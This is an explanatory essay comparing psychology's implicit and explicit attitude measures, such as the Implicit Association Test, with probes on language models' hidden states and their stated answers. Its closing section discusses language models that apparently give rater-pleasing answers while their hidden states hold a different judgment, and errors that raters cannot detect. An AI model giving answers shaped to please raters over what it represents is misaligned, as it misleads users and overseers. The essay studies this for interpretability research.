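# Implicit and explicit attitude measures in psychology as an analogy for gaps between language models' hidden states and their answers

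## What do association tests and hidden-state probes measure, and how?

Psychologists who study attitudes use two kinds of measure. In a self-report, or explicit measure, people say what they think or feel. With an implicit measure, psychologists infer an attitude from people's speed, errors or judgments on a task that does not ask about it. The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that report research with it. Psychologists still build new versions, and *Implementing multiple implicit association tests in Qualtrics* (Ream, Woodcock and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run several in one online survey.

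Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a similar choice. They can ask a model a question and read its answer, or they can examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing the question. They usually do the latter with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method, which researchers first applied mostly to linguistic properties. More recent probes target moral properties, such as whether a text permits or forbids an action.

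In both fields, a direct answer and an indirect score sometimes disagree. A person may report liking Black and White people equally, then sort faces and words faster when White faces share a key with good words. A language model's answer may treat a moral question as open while a probe on its hidden states gives a score favoring one side. Some psychologists have considered the indirect score truer, and some AI researchers now think the same of hidden states. In *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008) wrote that what such a disagreement means for a person is "controversial, but it is important." The answer depends a good deal on what each procedure records.

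### The race IAT, block by block

*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) used data from a public website where visitors could report their attitudes toward two groups directly. They could choose one of five statements, ranging from a strong preference for one group to a strong preference for the other, with "equally" in the middle. They could also rate how warmly they felt toward each group, from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two ratings gave a second score. If a hypothetical visitor, Anna, picks the middle statement and gives both groups a 7, her self-report shows no preference.

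Anna then takes the race IAT. Faces and words appear one at a time in the middle of the screen, and she sorts each by pressing a left or right key. The faces are Black or White and the words are good or bad, so four categories share two keys. The test has seven blocks, usually with 190 items in all.

| Block | Items | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
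| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 5 | 30 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice, and their times do not count. In the combined blocks, faces and words alternate, so Anna has to keep both sorting rules in mind. If she presses the wrong key, the clock keeps running until she presses the right one, so errors lengthen her times. Half the participants start with Black faces paired with good words, because people tend to be faster at whichever pairing they do first.

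Anna only has to sort each item into its category, and each item has a correct answer. No one asks her what she thinks of a group. The test is based on the idea that sorting is easier when two categories that share a key are strongly associated. If she associates White with good more strongly than Black with good, she will be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7.

The D score turns that difference in speed into one number:

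D = (mean time with Black and good on one key − mean time with White and good on one key) ÷ standard deviation of all trials in both pairings

The standard deviation measures how widely her times scatter. If Anna averages 850 milliseconds when Black is paired with good and 700 milliseconds when White is paired with good, and the standard deviation of all those trials is 300 milliseconds, then D = (850 − 700) ÷ 300 = 0.5, a difference of half a standard deviation. By convention, a positive score indicates an automatic preference for White people, so her D score is inconsistent with her questionnaire answers.

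Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the fact that slower people produce bigger differences in milliseconds, whatever their associations. Someone who takes twice as long as Anna on every trial would average 1,700 and 1,400 milliseconds, a difference of 300 instead of 150, but the standard deviation would also double, to 600, so D would still be 0.5. Greenwald and colleagues tested this in 2003 on tens of thousands of website results. Scores correlated with average response time at between 0.16 and 0.30 under the older scoring methods, and close to zero under the variants of D. Researchers compute the quotient once for blocks 3 and 6 and once for blocks 4 and 7, then average the two. They exclude trials longer than ten seconds, as well as people who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast to sort faces carefully.

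A D score is relative, so Anna's 0.5 could come from warm associations with White people and neutral ones with Black people, or from neutral associations with White people and cold ones with Black people. The score's zero point is also disputed. The test's inventors took equal speed in the two pairings to mean no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the point of no preference on the race test is about half a standard deviation higher, so the usual scoring overstates the share of people with an implicit preference for White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues responded in their 2021 guidelines with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people, in which sets of three IATs were related in the way expected only if zero means no difference. This is good evidence for the usual zero point across IATs in general, but it depends on a theory of how associations balance one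 another and is less direct than a check on the race test alone.

Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, use "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured", so the word describes the procedure and leaves open whether the person tested is aware of the association. They list about eighteen such measures, and two besides the IAT come up often. In evaluative priming, a face appears just before a word that the person must classify as good or bad, and the score is how much the face speeds up or slows down the answer. In the affect misattribution procedure, which *An inkblot for attitudes* (2005) introduced, people see a face they should ignore and just after it rate how pleasant an unfamiliar Chinese character looks. The score is how far the face shifts the rating.

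### How researchers build a probe

The most literal way to apply this to AI would be to give a language model an IAT. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) did roughly that with 24 models, which sorted 32 words, half of them positive and half negative, as "self-interest" or "other-interest". Models do not hesitate over hard items as people do, so the study scored the categories they chose rather than their response times. According to the paper, the result should be treated as a measure of explicit semantic associations. This makes the test closer to a questionnaire than to the IAT Anna took, and a number taken from inside the model is a nearer counterpart to her D score.

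A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, computing one hidden state for each token at every layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers. A probe tests for a pattern across all of these numbers, because any one of them may mean nothing by itself.

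To build a moral probe, researchers first collect texts and label them, say "wrong" for one group and "acceptable" for the other. They run each text through the model and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), which separated permissive from prohibitive examples in three models, took the last token of the prompt, where the model has read everything and is about to answer. The researchers then fit a formula to the saved states:

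score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number added to the total. The dot means that each number in h is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. Fitting, usually by logistic regression, chooses w and b so that texts labeled "wrong" tend to score above zero and the others below it. Fitting does not change the language model.

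In an invented example, the hidden state h has only three numbers, (1, 0.5, 2), the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and b is −1. The products are 2, −0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5, and adding b gives a score of 1.5. The score is above zero, so the probe classifies the text as "wrong". Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability, here 82%.

A probe with 3,584 weights, fitted on a few hundred texts, can nearly always sort those texts correctly, so it has to be tested on new ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) used logical arguments with 30 different structures. The probe was fitted on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, and this was repeated until every structure had served as the test. A probe that had only picked up the quirks of particular arguments would fail on the structure left out.

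What a probe measures depends on the labels and on how well the texts isolate them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six probes, one for each basic kind of moral concern in a theory from psychology. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) wanted to probe for people's motives, such as duty or the wish to harm someone. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, identical except for the sentence that gives the person's reason. If the versions had also differed in topic, a probe could have learned the topic and still looked accurate.

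Probes are built differently from the IAT. The formula for D was fixed before Anna took the test, and nobody had adjusted it using people whose attitudes they already knew. A probe's formula has to be fitted to examples labeled with the right answers. High accuracy on new examples then shows that the property can be decoded from the hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, points out that this does not show that the model relies on the property when it answers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which gave probes their name, already used the same linear formula and claimed only that probes measure how well a straight boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

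### From the hidden state to the answer

After its last layer, the model turns the hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. It does this by multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each token's score is called a logit, and the higher the logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next. The model normally does this only at the end, but *PatchLens* (2026) explains that researchers can apply the same matrix at an earlier layer to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

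For a yes-or-no question, the interesting quantity is the logit margin: the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Villuri and colleagues write it as

m = u · h

where h is now the final hidden state and u is the row for "yes" minus the row for "no". This has the same form as a probe. The difference is who chose the weights. Researchers fit w to their labels, while u comes from the model's own training and is what the model uses to pick its answer. If it must reply with one of the two words and takes the likelier one, it answers "yes" whenever m is above zero and "no" whenever m is below.

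The path therefore runs from hidden states in the middle layers, where researchers often place a probe, to the final hidden state, then to the margin and then to the answer. The final hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while the margin is a single number that determines the answer in a forced choice. A judgment present in the final hidden state can be lost on the way to the answer, and within a single forced choice no later step can recover it. When the model writes freely, its answer can also fail to match the margin because it may use neither word. One model with 8 billion parameters used neither in 113 of 1,200 replies, although Villuri and colleagues had asked for exactly one word, YES or NO.

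In an invented example, a mother secretly reads her teenage son's messages because she fears he is in trouble. She finds nothing and never tells him. The prompt asks whether what she did was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, a probe in a middle layer gives 1.5, on the "wrong" side. After the final layer, the logit is 14.2 for "Yes" and 12.9 for "No", a margin of 1.3, also on the "wrong" side. But the logit for "It" is higher, at 15.1, and the model begins with "It" and goes on to write that the answer depends on the boy's age and on what she had reason to fear.

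This is a probe–output gap, because the internal readout is "wrong" while the model's written verdict is "it depends". The same numbers would appear if the model were withholding its view, if the probe had simply learned to react to words like "secretly", or if the model had worked out what most people would say and then given a more careful answer of its own. The gap also depends on which answers the prompt allows. If the prompt had allowed only "yes" or "no", the model would have answered "yes", in agreement with the probe.

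Wu and Shi took more care than usual to make a probe's scores comparable with a model's answers. They gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing fraud, and asked it to rate statements about the doctor's motives from 1 to 6. They took the probe score and the rating from the same token, computing the rating as the average of the six digits weighted by their probabilities. They then put both on one scale, where 1 is the typical value for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the typical value for texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, concern for others scored 0.05 on the probe and 0.79 on the rating. The wish to harm the colleague scored 0.10 on the probe and −0.02 on the rating, a difference well within the margin of error. The model's answers therefore attributed more kindness to the doctor than the probe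 found in its hidden states, but they did not conceal a suspicion of malice.

A common scale lets us say that the rating exceeded the internal reading, and by how much. Anna's D score of 0.5 and her warmth difference of 0 are in different units, so we can't compare them this way. Calling one larger than the other would assume that zero means the same thing on both measures.

### Terms for judging a measure

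The terms psychologists use to evaluate tests also apply to probes. Suppose a licensing office devises a timed computer test to identify unsafe drivers.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or split into halves. If a driver scores 80 on a driving test on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, with nothing learned or forgotten in between, the test is unreliable. Agreement between the halves of one sitting is called internal consistency, and agreement between two sittings is called test–retest reliability. A test can have high internal consistency but low test–retest reliability, for example when a driver is tired throughout Monday's sitting and fresh on Tuesday. Greenwald and colleagues compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which is too noisy to describe one patient on its own, so researchers average several.

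The criterion is the outcome the measure should predict. For the driving test, it might be crashes in the first two years. Predictive validity is how strongly scores correlate with the criterion, where a correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. If drivers with bad scores crash more, the test has some predictive validity. For a race IAT, the criterion could be how a manager treats Black and White applicants, and for a moral probe, it could be what a model does while carrying out a task.

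Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction when a simpler one is already in use. Suppose a licensing office uses a computer test to predict crashes. The office already knows every driver's age, and young drivers crash more often. If the test mostly identifies young drivers, it will predict crashes but add little to what the office could predict from age. For attitudes, the simpler measure is the self-report. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, a study of attitudes to hair texture, cites earlier work in which implicit and explicit attitudes each improved predictions based on the other. For a probe, the simpler measure is the model's answer, or the logit margin if the logits are available.

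Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not respond to things it isn't meant to measure. If a driving test has long written instructions and slow readers do badly, it is partly a reading test. Villuri and colleagues checked their method for this fault with a maze task. The model had to say whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves, and it could not follow the longer series. A probe that did well on those would have been picking up something other than what the model had worked out. The probe did barely better than chance, as expected if the method does not have this fault.

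Method variance means differences in scores that come from the kind of task rather than the thing measured. Some people are good at any timed computer test, whether it concerns driving or spelling. Scores on two such tests will therefore correlate more strongly than the underlying skills do, while scores on a timed test and a questionnaire about the same skill may correlate less. The IAT has a similar problem because its combined blocks require people to switch between sorting faces and sorting words. The editorial *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)* lists the effect of this switching among the things besides the association that influence the score.

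Probe studies often report results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a risk score for drivers has an AUC of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that a random driver who crashed has a higher score than a random driver who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUC can be high even when accuracy is poor. In the clearest example, Villuri and colleagues asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of which were valid, followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers had an AUC of 0.5. The logit margin for the same questions had an AUC of 0.887, and a probe in layer 18 had an AUC of 0.964. The model always answered YES because the margin was above zero for every conclusion, but the margin was usually higher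 for the valid ones. Raising the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 increased the model's accuracy to 81%.

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the cut-off doesn't change it. A correlation doesn't depend on where zero is either. But we need to know where zero is to say that Anna prefers White people, or that a model judges the mother's snooping to be wrong, and we can't work that out from a good correlation or a high AUC.

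## Why did psychologists take implicit scores to be truer than self-reports?

Anna's questionnaire shows no preference, while her D score of 0.5 shows one. Psychologists have given two reasons for believing the D score. One is that Anna knows how she feels but would rather not say, and the other is that she doesn't know. Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) gave both in one sentence of *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*, writing that people may be unaware of their true sentiments about race or reluctant to reveal them. Writers on implicit measures have often failed to distinguish the two reasons since then, although different evidence bears on each.

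Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition: Attitudes, Self-Esteem, and Stereotypes*, distinguished two reasons for measuring attitudes indirectly. They wrote that if the worry is that people adjust their answers to look good, an indirect measure is desirable but "not theoretically essential", because a researcher who could get people to be frank could just ask them. If people cannot find the attitude by looking inward, being frank doesn't help, and an indirect measure becomes essential. The two best-known implicit measures grew out of these two concerns. Gawronski (2019), in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, traces evaluative priming to research on attitudes that come to mind automatically, which made no claim that people are unaware of them. The IAT came from research on memories that affect people without their recalling them.

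### The editing argument

In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a way to get people to answer frankly. They attached participants to an apparatus that supposedly read their true attitudes from physiological responses. The apparatus was fake, hence the name "bogus pipeline", but participants who believed in it had little reason to give a polite answer that they thought it would expose. According to Fazio and colleagues, people attached to the apparatus gave different answers from people who filled in ordinary questionnaires. We would expect this if people edit their answers, because the apparatus gave them no new information about their attitudes and only made editing seem pointless.

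The method requires an elaborate deception, and it still relies on what people say. Fazio and colleagues wanted a "bona fide" pipeline that would measure attitudes without asking about them. They used evaluative priming, telling students that the study was about how automatically people judge the meaning of words. A first round without faces gave a baseline time for each of 24 adjectives. In the second round, a face appeared for about a third of a second before each adjective, and students were told that the faces were part of a memory exercise. The 45 White students in the first study were relatively quick to judge good words after White faces and bad words after Black faces. The eight Black students showed the opposite pattern.

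These scores did not match the students' answers on the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire designed so that people would not feel a need to edit their responses. It asks, for instance, whether Black people have received more economically than they deserve. In a second study, students with more negative priming scores even tended to give less prejudiced answers.

The third study tested for editing directly. Fazio and colleagues picked 58 students whose earlier answers to the questionnaire had been among the more prejudiced, and paired students with the same score. Two or three months later, one member of each pair answered it again for a Black woman and the other for a White woman. Each experimenter said she would personally type the answers into a computer. Scores dropped in both groups, but much further with the Black experimenter. People chosen for high scores tend to score lower the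 second time anyway, which may explain the drop with the White experimenter but not the difference between the groups. The order of the students also changed, with new scores correlating with old ones at 0.68 for the White experimenter and 0.29 for the Black experimenter. Some students had evidently edited more than others, so researchers can't correct for editing by adding a constant to everyone's score.

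A fourth study measured how much each of 117 students wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. One item read, "If I have a prejudiced thought or feeling, I keep it to myself." Among students with little of this motivation, negative priming scores went with prejudiced answers, as they should if both reflect the same attitude. Among highly motivated students the relation reversed, and Fazio and colleagues suggest that these students overcorrected. The pattern supports the argument that people edit their answers, but the effect was small. Adding it to the analysis explained another 3% of the differences in questionnaire scores, and political conservatism predicted those scores much better.

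Fazio had already proposed a theory that makes sense of these results, the MODE model ("Motivation and Opportunity as Determinants"). In this model, a person has one attitude toward a thing, which is a link in memory between the thing and an evaluation of it. If the link is strong, seeing the thing brings the evaluation to mind at once. Olson and Fazio (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, call this automatic evaluation the "starting point" for what the person says or does. The person can depart from it only with both a motive (such as wanting to be accurate or to seem fair) and an opportunity (enough time and attention). Anna has both when she fills in a questionnaire, but during a timed sorting task she has the motive and little opportunity.

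The MODE model predicts that judgments will follow the automatic evaluation when people lack either the motivation or the opportunity to deliberate. Olson and Fazio describe an experiment in which everyone had plenty of time to judge the quality of research on the death penalty. People whose attitudes came to mind easily rated studies higher when they agreed with the conclusions. This bias disappeared among those who expected the researchers to publish their ratings and compare them with an expert panel's. For race, the model predicts that implicit and explicit scores will agree better among people who care little about seeming prejudiced, and Gawronski cites several studies that found this. The same explanation may apply to attitudes unrelated to prejudice. In *Reporting Tendencies Underlie Discrepancies Between Implicit and Explicit Measures of Self-Esteem*, Olson, Fazio and Hermann traced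 gaps between the two kinds of self-esteem score to the way people present themselves, and saw no need to assume that people have a separate, unconscious self-esteem.

### The access argument

Greenwald and Banaji started from a memory experiment in which people glance through a list of words and later complete word fragments. They tend to complete the fragments with words from the list, even when they can't remember seeing those words. Greenwald and Banaji proposed that attitudes can work in the same way. They defined an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that people cannot identify by introspection, or identify wrongly, and that affects how favorably they respond to something.

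If this is right, Anna isn't hiding anything. Mahzarin Banaji made the same point about people in general in Harvard Magazine's *Stealthy Attitudes* (2002): "They truly believe that their attitude is neutral". The argument also doesn't depend on Freud's idea that people push unwelcome feelings out of consciousness. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, consider repression a less common obstacle to knowing ourselves than the fact that introspection can't reach much of the mind, including some of our attitudes.

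The two arguments imply different results for the bogus pipeline. People who edit their answers should answer differently once attached to the machine, while people who sincerely believe they are neutral should give the same answer, unless being attached makes them wonder what the machine will find. If the access argument is right, people should also be poor at guessing their own implicit scores, which the editing argument gives no reason to expect.

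A related theory explains how one person could come to have two attitudes toward the same thing. Most psychologists had assumed that when people change their minds, the new attitude replaces the old. Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler argued in 2000 that the old one can remain in memory. A woman who grew up afraid of dogs and came to like them would then have two evaluations of dogs, an old one that comes to mind automatically and a new one that takes effort to retrieve. She expresses the new one only if she has the mental capacity to retrieve it and it overrides the old one. If she is tired or in a hurry, she should show the old fear.

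The MODE model also predicts that people will fall back on their automatic evaluation when they are in a hurry, so an experiment with time pressure can't easily decide between the theories. They differ over whether memory stores two evaluations or one that people sometimes have reason to depart from. Even if there are two, neither has to be unconscious, since the woman may know that she still flinches at dogs.

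### Predicting one's own score

For years the main evidence for the access argument was that implicit and explicit scores correlate weakly. Gawronski points out that the correlation would also be weak if people edited their self-reports or if the two tests covered different things. In 2014, Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair tested the argument more directly by asking people to predict their results on five IATs before taking them. *Awareness and Calibration* lists the five comparisons: Black, Asian and Latino people, each against White people; celebrities against regular people; and children against adults.

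Hahn and colleagues correlated each participant's five predictions with their five scores and found a median correlation of about 0.65. According to Gawronski, it made no difference whether participants had taken an IAT before, how much the researchers told them about it, or whether the researchers called it a measure of "true beliefs" or of "cultural associations". The participants' ordinary self-reports were, as usual, weakly related to their IAT scores. They evidently knew something about their reactions that did not show up in their questionnaire answers.

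Later work by the same group found a somewhat weaker effect. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications that the original lead author had run or closely supervised. The average correlation, corrected for measurement error, was 0.56. It was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online, with a similar difference between students and the general public.

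People might predict their own IAT scores well by guessing what everyone's scores look like. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested this with five IATs on gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge predicted part of the pattern, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than the predictions of randomly chosen others did.

This kind of correlation measures only how well someone predicts the pattern across the five tests. Suppose Anna expects her strongest preference on the Black–White test and her weakest on the test with children, and is right. Her correlation will be high even if every score is twice as large as she expected. This helps explain why many visitors to the IAT website are surprised by their results. Goedderz (2023) reports that the same people who predict the pattern accurately also underestimate their scores and mislabel them.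 Gawronski argues that the surprise may come from the labels. The website's cutoffs for "slight" and "strong" scores are a choice, and a visitor may draw those lines elsewhere.

*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* provides the best evidence on the other side, from eight experiments with 6,794 people. People already know a good deal about racial groups and their own opinions of them, so they could infer a likely IAT score without being aware of the implicit attitude itself. The researchers therefore created new attitudes in the laboratory and shifted the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. On average, people's predictions of their implicit attitudes followed their explicit attitudes. The standardized relation between predicted and actual implicit attitudes was 0.38 among participants whose two attitudes agreed and 0.11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The researchers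 concluded that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people predict them mostly by inference.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the two conclusions. Anna may know how she reacts to people of different races because she has had a lifetime to watch herself, whereas a participant whose attitude is a few minutes old has had no such chance. The philosopher Jules Holroyd, whose view *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses, draws a similar distinction between observing an attitude in one's behavior and being aware of it through introspection. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that people in the 2014 study predicted behavior they had not yet had a chance to observe. But they could have inferred it from earlier behavior, as people who have often been seasick can predict how they will feel on the next boat.

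How people know their attitudes matters for Greenwald and Banaji's definition, which concerns introspection. The more popular claim is that people like Anna have no idea what the test will show, and a correlation of 0.56 counts against that however they manage it. The correlation is still well short of perfect knowledge. In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) say that strong evidence of unawareness is "surprisingly scarce", not that people know everything about their attitudes.

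Predicting the scores can also change what people report. In the first three of the six studies in Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases*, people who predicted their IAT responses to pictures of minority groups then gave self-reports closer to their implicit scores. In the other three, they became more willing to acknowledge being racially biased. Some people seem able to report these reactions once someone directs their attention to them, without a machine or a deception. Their earlier answers may have been incomplete because nobody had asked about first reactions.

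### Editing an implicit score

People can edit their implicit scores, at least to some extent, though the editing argument also assumes that they can't edit them as they edit a questionnaire. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research in which people controlled or even faked their IAT responses, and links this to their awareness of how they will do on the test.

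The D formula shows how easily this could work. If Anna deliberately takes 150 milliseconds longer over each item when White faces share a key with good words, her average rises from 700 to 850 milliseconds, the same as in the other pairing, and D is 0. If she takes 300 milliseconds longer, and the standard deviation stays at 300, D is −0.5 and indicates a preference for Black people. Both delays are too short for the ten-second cut-off to catch. To fake the IAT, Anna has to realize which pairing to slow down on and keep it up over dozens of items, whereas on a questionnaire she only has to tick a different box. The test therefore still gives some protection against people who haven't thought about how it works.

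People may also shift their implicit scores without trying to fake them. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht notes that these scores change with the race of the experimenter and with whether people take the test in public or in private. Fazio and colleagues had used the effect of the experimenter's race to show that people could edit their answers on the Modern Racism Scale. It would be inconsistent to count that effect against a questionnaire but overlook it in an implicit measure.

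### The case for going back to self-reports

Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, combine these and other objections into a general argument, rejecting six advantages that researchers have claimed for implicit measures. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*, summarizes their replies.

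| Alleged advantage of implicit measures | Reply |
|---|---|
| Social pressure and context affect them less | Scores also change with the setting, for example when an experimenter stresses unprejudiced answers |
| They reach unconscious thoughts and feelings | People can predict their own scores fairly well |
| They are better for studying automatic processes | Self-reports can do this too, if people answer quickly or researchers use methods that separate automatic from controlled influences |
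| They are more robust | Scores are as malleable as self-reports |
| They capture simple associations between ideas | Self-reports capture these more reliably when researchers use the same separating methods |
| They reveal bias across a whole society | Averages of self-reports show similar patterns and often predict better |

Most of these replies show at best that the two measures are equally good. The second reply is also weaker than the rest, because the experiments with newly created attitudes suggest the opposite. The claim that self-reports are *better* depends more on three advantages that Corneille and Gawronski attribute to them. Self-reports are more reliable, within one sitting and from one sitting to the next. They predict behavior better, including spontaneous behavior, which was supposed to be the strength of implicit measures. They are also more flexible. A questionnaire can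 ask Anna whether she would be comfortable with a Black manager and why, while an IAT can only have her sort things into pairs of categories.

Gawronski is an unlikely person to make this argument. He and Galen Bodenhausen developed the Associative-Propositional Evaluation model, which Corneille and Hütter list among the most influential theories of how people acquire attitudes in *Implicit?* (2020). The model distinguishes mere links between ideas, such as aspirin and headaches, from beliefs about how they are related, such as that aspirin relieves headaches. In an earlier article, *Ten Frequently Asked Questions About Implicit Measures*, Gawronski already doubted many common assumptions about these measures but still called them "a valuable addition to the toolbox". It would be hard to attribute his change of emphasis to unfamiliarity with the research or hostility to it, though the change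 doesn't prove that the newer argument is right.

The argument is also narrower than its title. *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (Corneille and Gawronski, 2025), a response to a critic, clarifies that it applies to the tests psychologists usually call implicit measures, not to every task that uses response times. A reader who commented on Inzlicht's essay objected that if implicit and explicit bias are different things, it is odd to ask which test measures bias better. This is a fair point about the comparison, but defenders of the IAT still have to show that the test measures implicit bias.

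### Bias on a test and bias one is unaware of

Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick argue in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022) that bias on an implicit measure is not the same as implicit bias. They define implicit bias as an effect of someone's race, gender or other social category on how a person behaves toward them, when that person is unaware of the effect. One of their examples is a call to the police about a Black person who was waiting for a friend at a café. The call is an instance of implicit bias if the caller would not have made it about a White person and doesn't realize this.

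An IAT score usually fails the second condition, because most people notice during the test that one pairing is harder. Inzlicht took an IAT as a graduate student in 1998, quickly noticed that Black faces were harder to pair with good words than with bad ones, and drew an unhappy conclusion before anyone had explained a score. Anna may also have felt herself slowing down. If so, the effect of race on her key presses is a bias on an implicit measure, but she is aware of it.

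Implicit bias can also show up in an explicit measure. Suppose a manager reads two equally good applications, rates the one from a Black applicant lower on a ten-point scale, and sincerely attributes the lower rating to the cover letter. The manager answered a direct question, but race affected the answer without the manager knowing. To detect this, a researcher would vary the applicant's race and ask the manager what the rating was based on. The manager's D score wouldn't establish that race affected the rating or that the manager was unaware of it.

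In *Six Lessons*, Gawronski distinguishes being unaware of an attitude, of where it came from, and of its effects. People often can't say where their attitudes came from, but this is equally true of attitudes they report openly. Gawronski thinks unawareness of effects is the most likely of the three to be specific to implicit measures, though the evidence is thin. In a 2003 study by Gawronski and two colleagues, people with more bias on an IAT interpreted ambiguous behavior by a member of another group more negatively, even when they were keen to avoid prejudice. Scores on an explicit measure showed no such relation. But the IAT used faces, while the explicit measure asked for agreement with statements about cultural differences, so the two measures differed in content as well as type.

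The inventors of the IAT have moved away from the view that it measures unconscious attitudes. Corneille and Hütter quote a 2017 article in which Greenwald and Banaji distinguished indirect measures from measures of something unconscious, and admitted that they sometimes failed to keep to this distinction. Greenwald and Lai's 2019 review also uses "implicit" to describe the measurement procedure, though its abstract still mentions attitudes "of which the actor may lack awareness".

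### First reactions and considered judgments

Even if both original arguments were correct, and people edited their answers and lacked access to some of their attitudes, implicit scores would not necessarily measure their true attitudes.

Suppose a man named Ben, like Anna, has a D score of 0.5 and chooses "equally" on the questionnaire. Ben is worried about who will read his answers, and would admit to preferring White people if he were attached to the bogus pipeline. Anna has noticed her first reaction, thinks it unfair, and tries not to act on it, so she would choose "equally" with or without the pipeline. The D score is therefore closer to what Ben privately thinks, while the questionnaire is closer to what Anna thinks. Both depart from an automatic reaction before they answer, and a researcher couldn't distinguish them using either test.

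Even Fazio and colleagues, who coined the phrase "bona fide pipeline", did not treat the automatic reaction as the whole of a person's attitude. They called people who have no negative automatic reaction "truly nonprejudiced" and people who have one and don't mind it "truly prejudiced". They put people who have one but resist it in a separate group, and wrote that their motives range from sincere distaste for the reaction to concern about appearances. The more sincere the distaste, the closer they considered the person to being truly free of prejudice.

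Coming first doesn't make the reaction more genuine either. Olson and Fazio mention that the sight of a cigarette can set off a craving in a smoker. Someone who quit last year may still feel the craving and also mean it when she says she doesn't want to smoke. If a test revealed a craving she hadn't known about, she would learn something useful, perhaps that she should stay away from smokers for a while, but her decision to quit would be no less sincere.

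The more informative score can depend on what a researcher wants to know. In the first study by Fazio and colleagues, White students talked for about ten minutes with a Black experimenter, who then rated how friendly and interested they had been. Her ratings correlated with the students' priming scores at 0.31 and had almost no relation to their questionnaire scores. The students also gave their opinion of the 1992 verdict that acquitted four White police officers of beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Those opinions correlated with the questionnaire scores at −0.53, meaning that students who gave more prejudiced answers tended to approve more of the verdict, and had almost no relation to the priming scores.

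## Why trust a model's hidden states over its answers, and how close is the parallel?

In the invented example of a mother who secretly reads her son's messages, a probe scored her act as wrong, while the model wrote that it depends. People who would trust the probe over the answer usually argue that training has taught the model to give answers people like. Fazio and colleagues made a similar argument about students who wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

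### The argument from training

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written, then usually adjust it so that people, or models standing in for them, rate its answers more highly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that neither step directly rewards truth. A model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained for high ratings may make errors that its raters can't detect. But working out what is true helps with many tasks, so the same training may produce hidden states that represent the truth. Burns and colleagues expect the problem to persist in larger models because it comes from what training rewards, not from a lack of ability.

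The same reasoning applies to moral questions. Suppose raters like balanced answers and score "it depends" above "yes, that was wrong". Training will make "it depends" more likely. Raters don't see the hidden states, so they don't score those for balance. A small change near the output might be enough to produce the preferred answer, leaving a judgment of "wrong" intact in the middle layers. If so, a probe could recover the answer the model would have given without training on these ratings.

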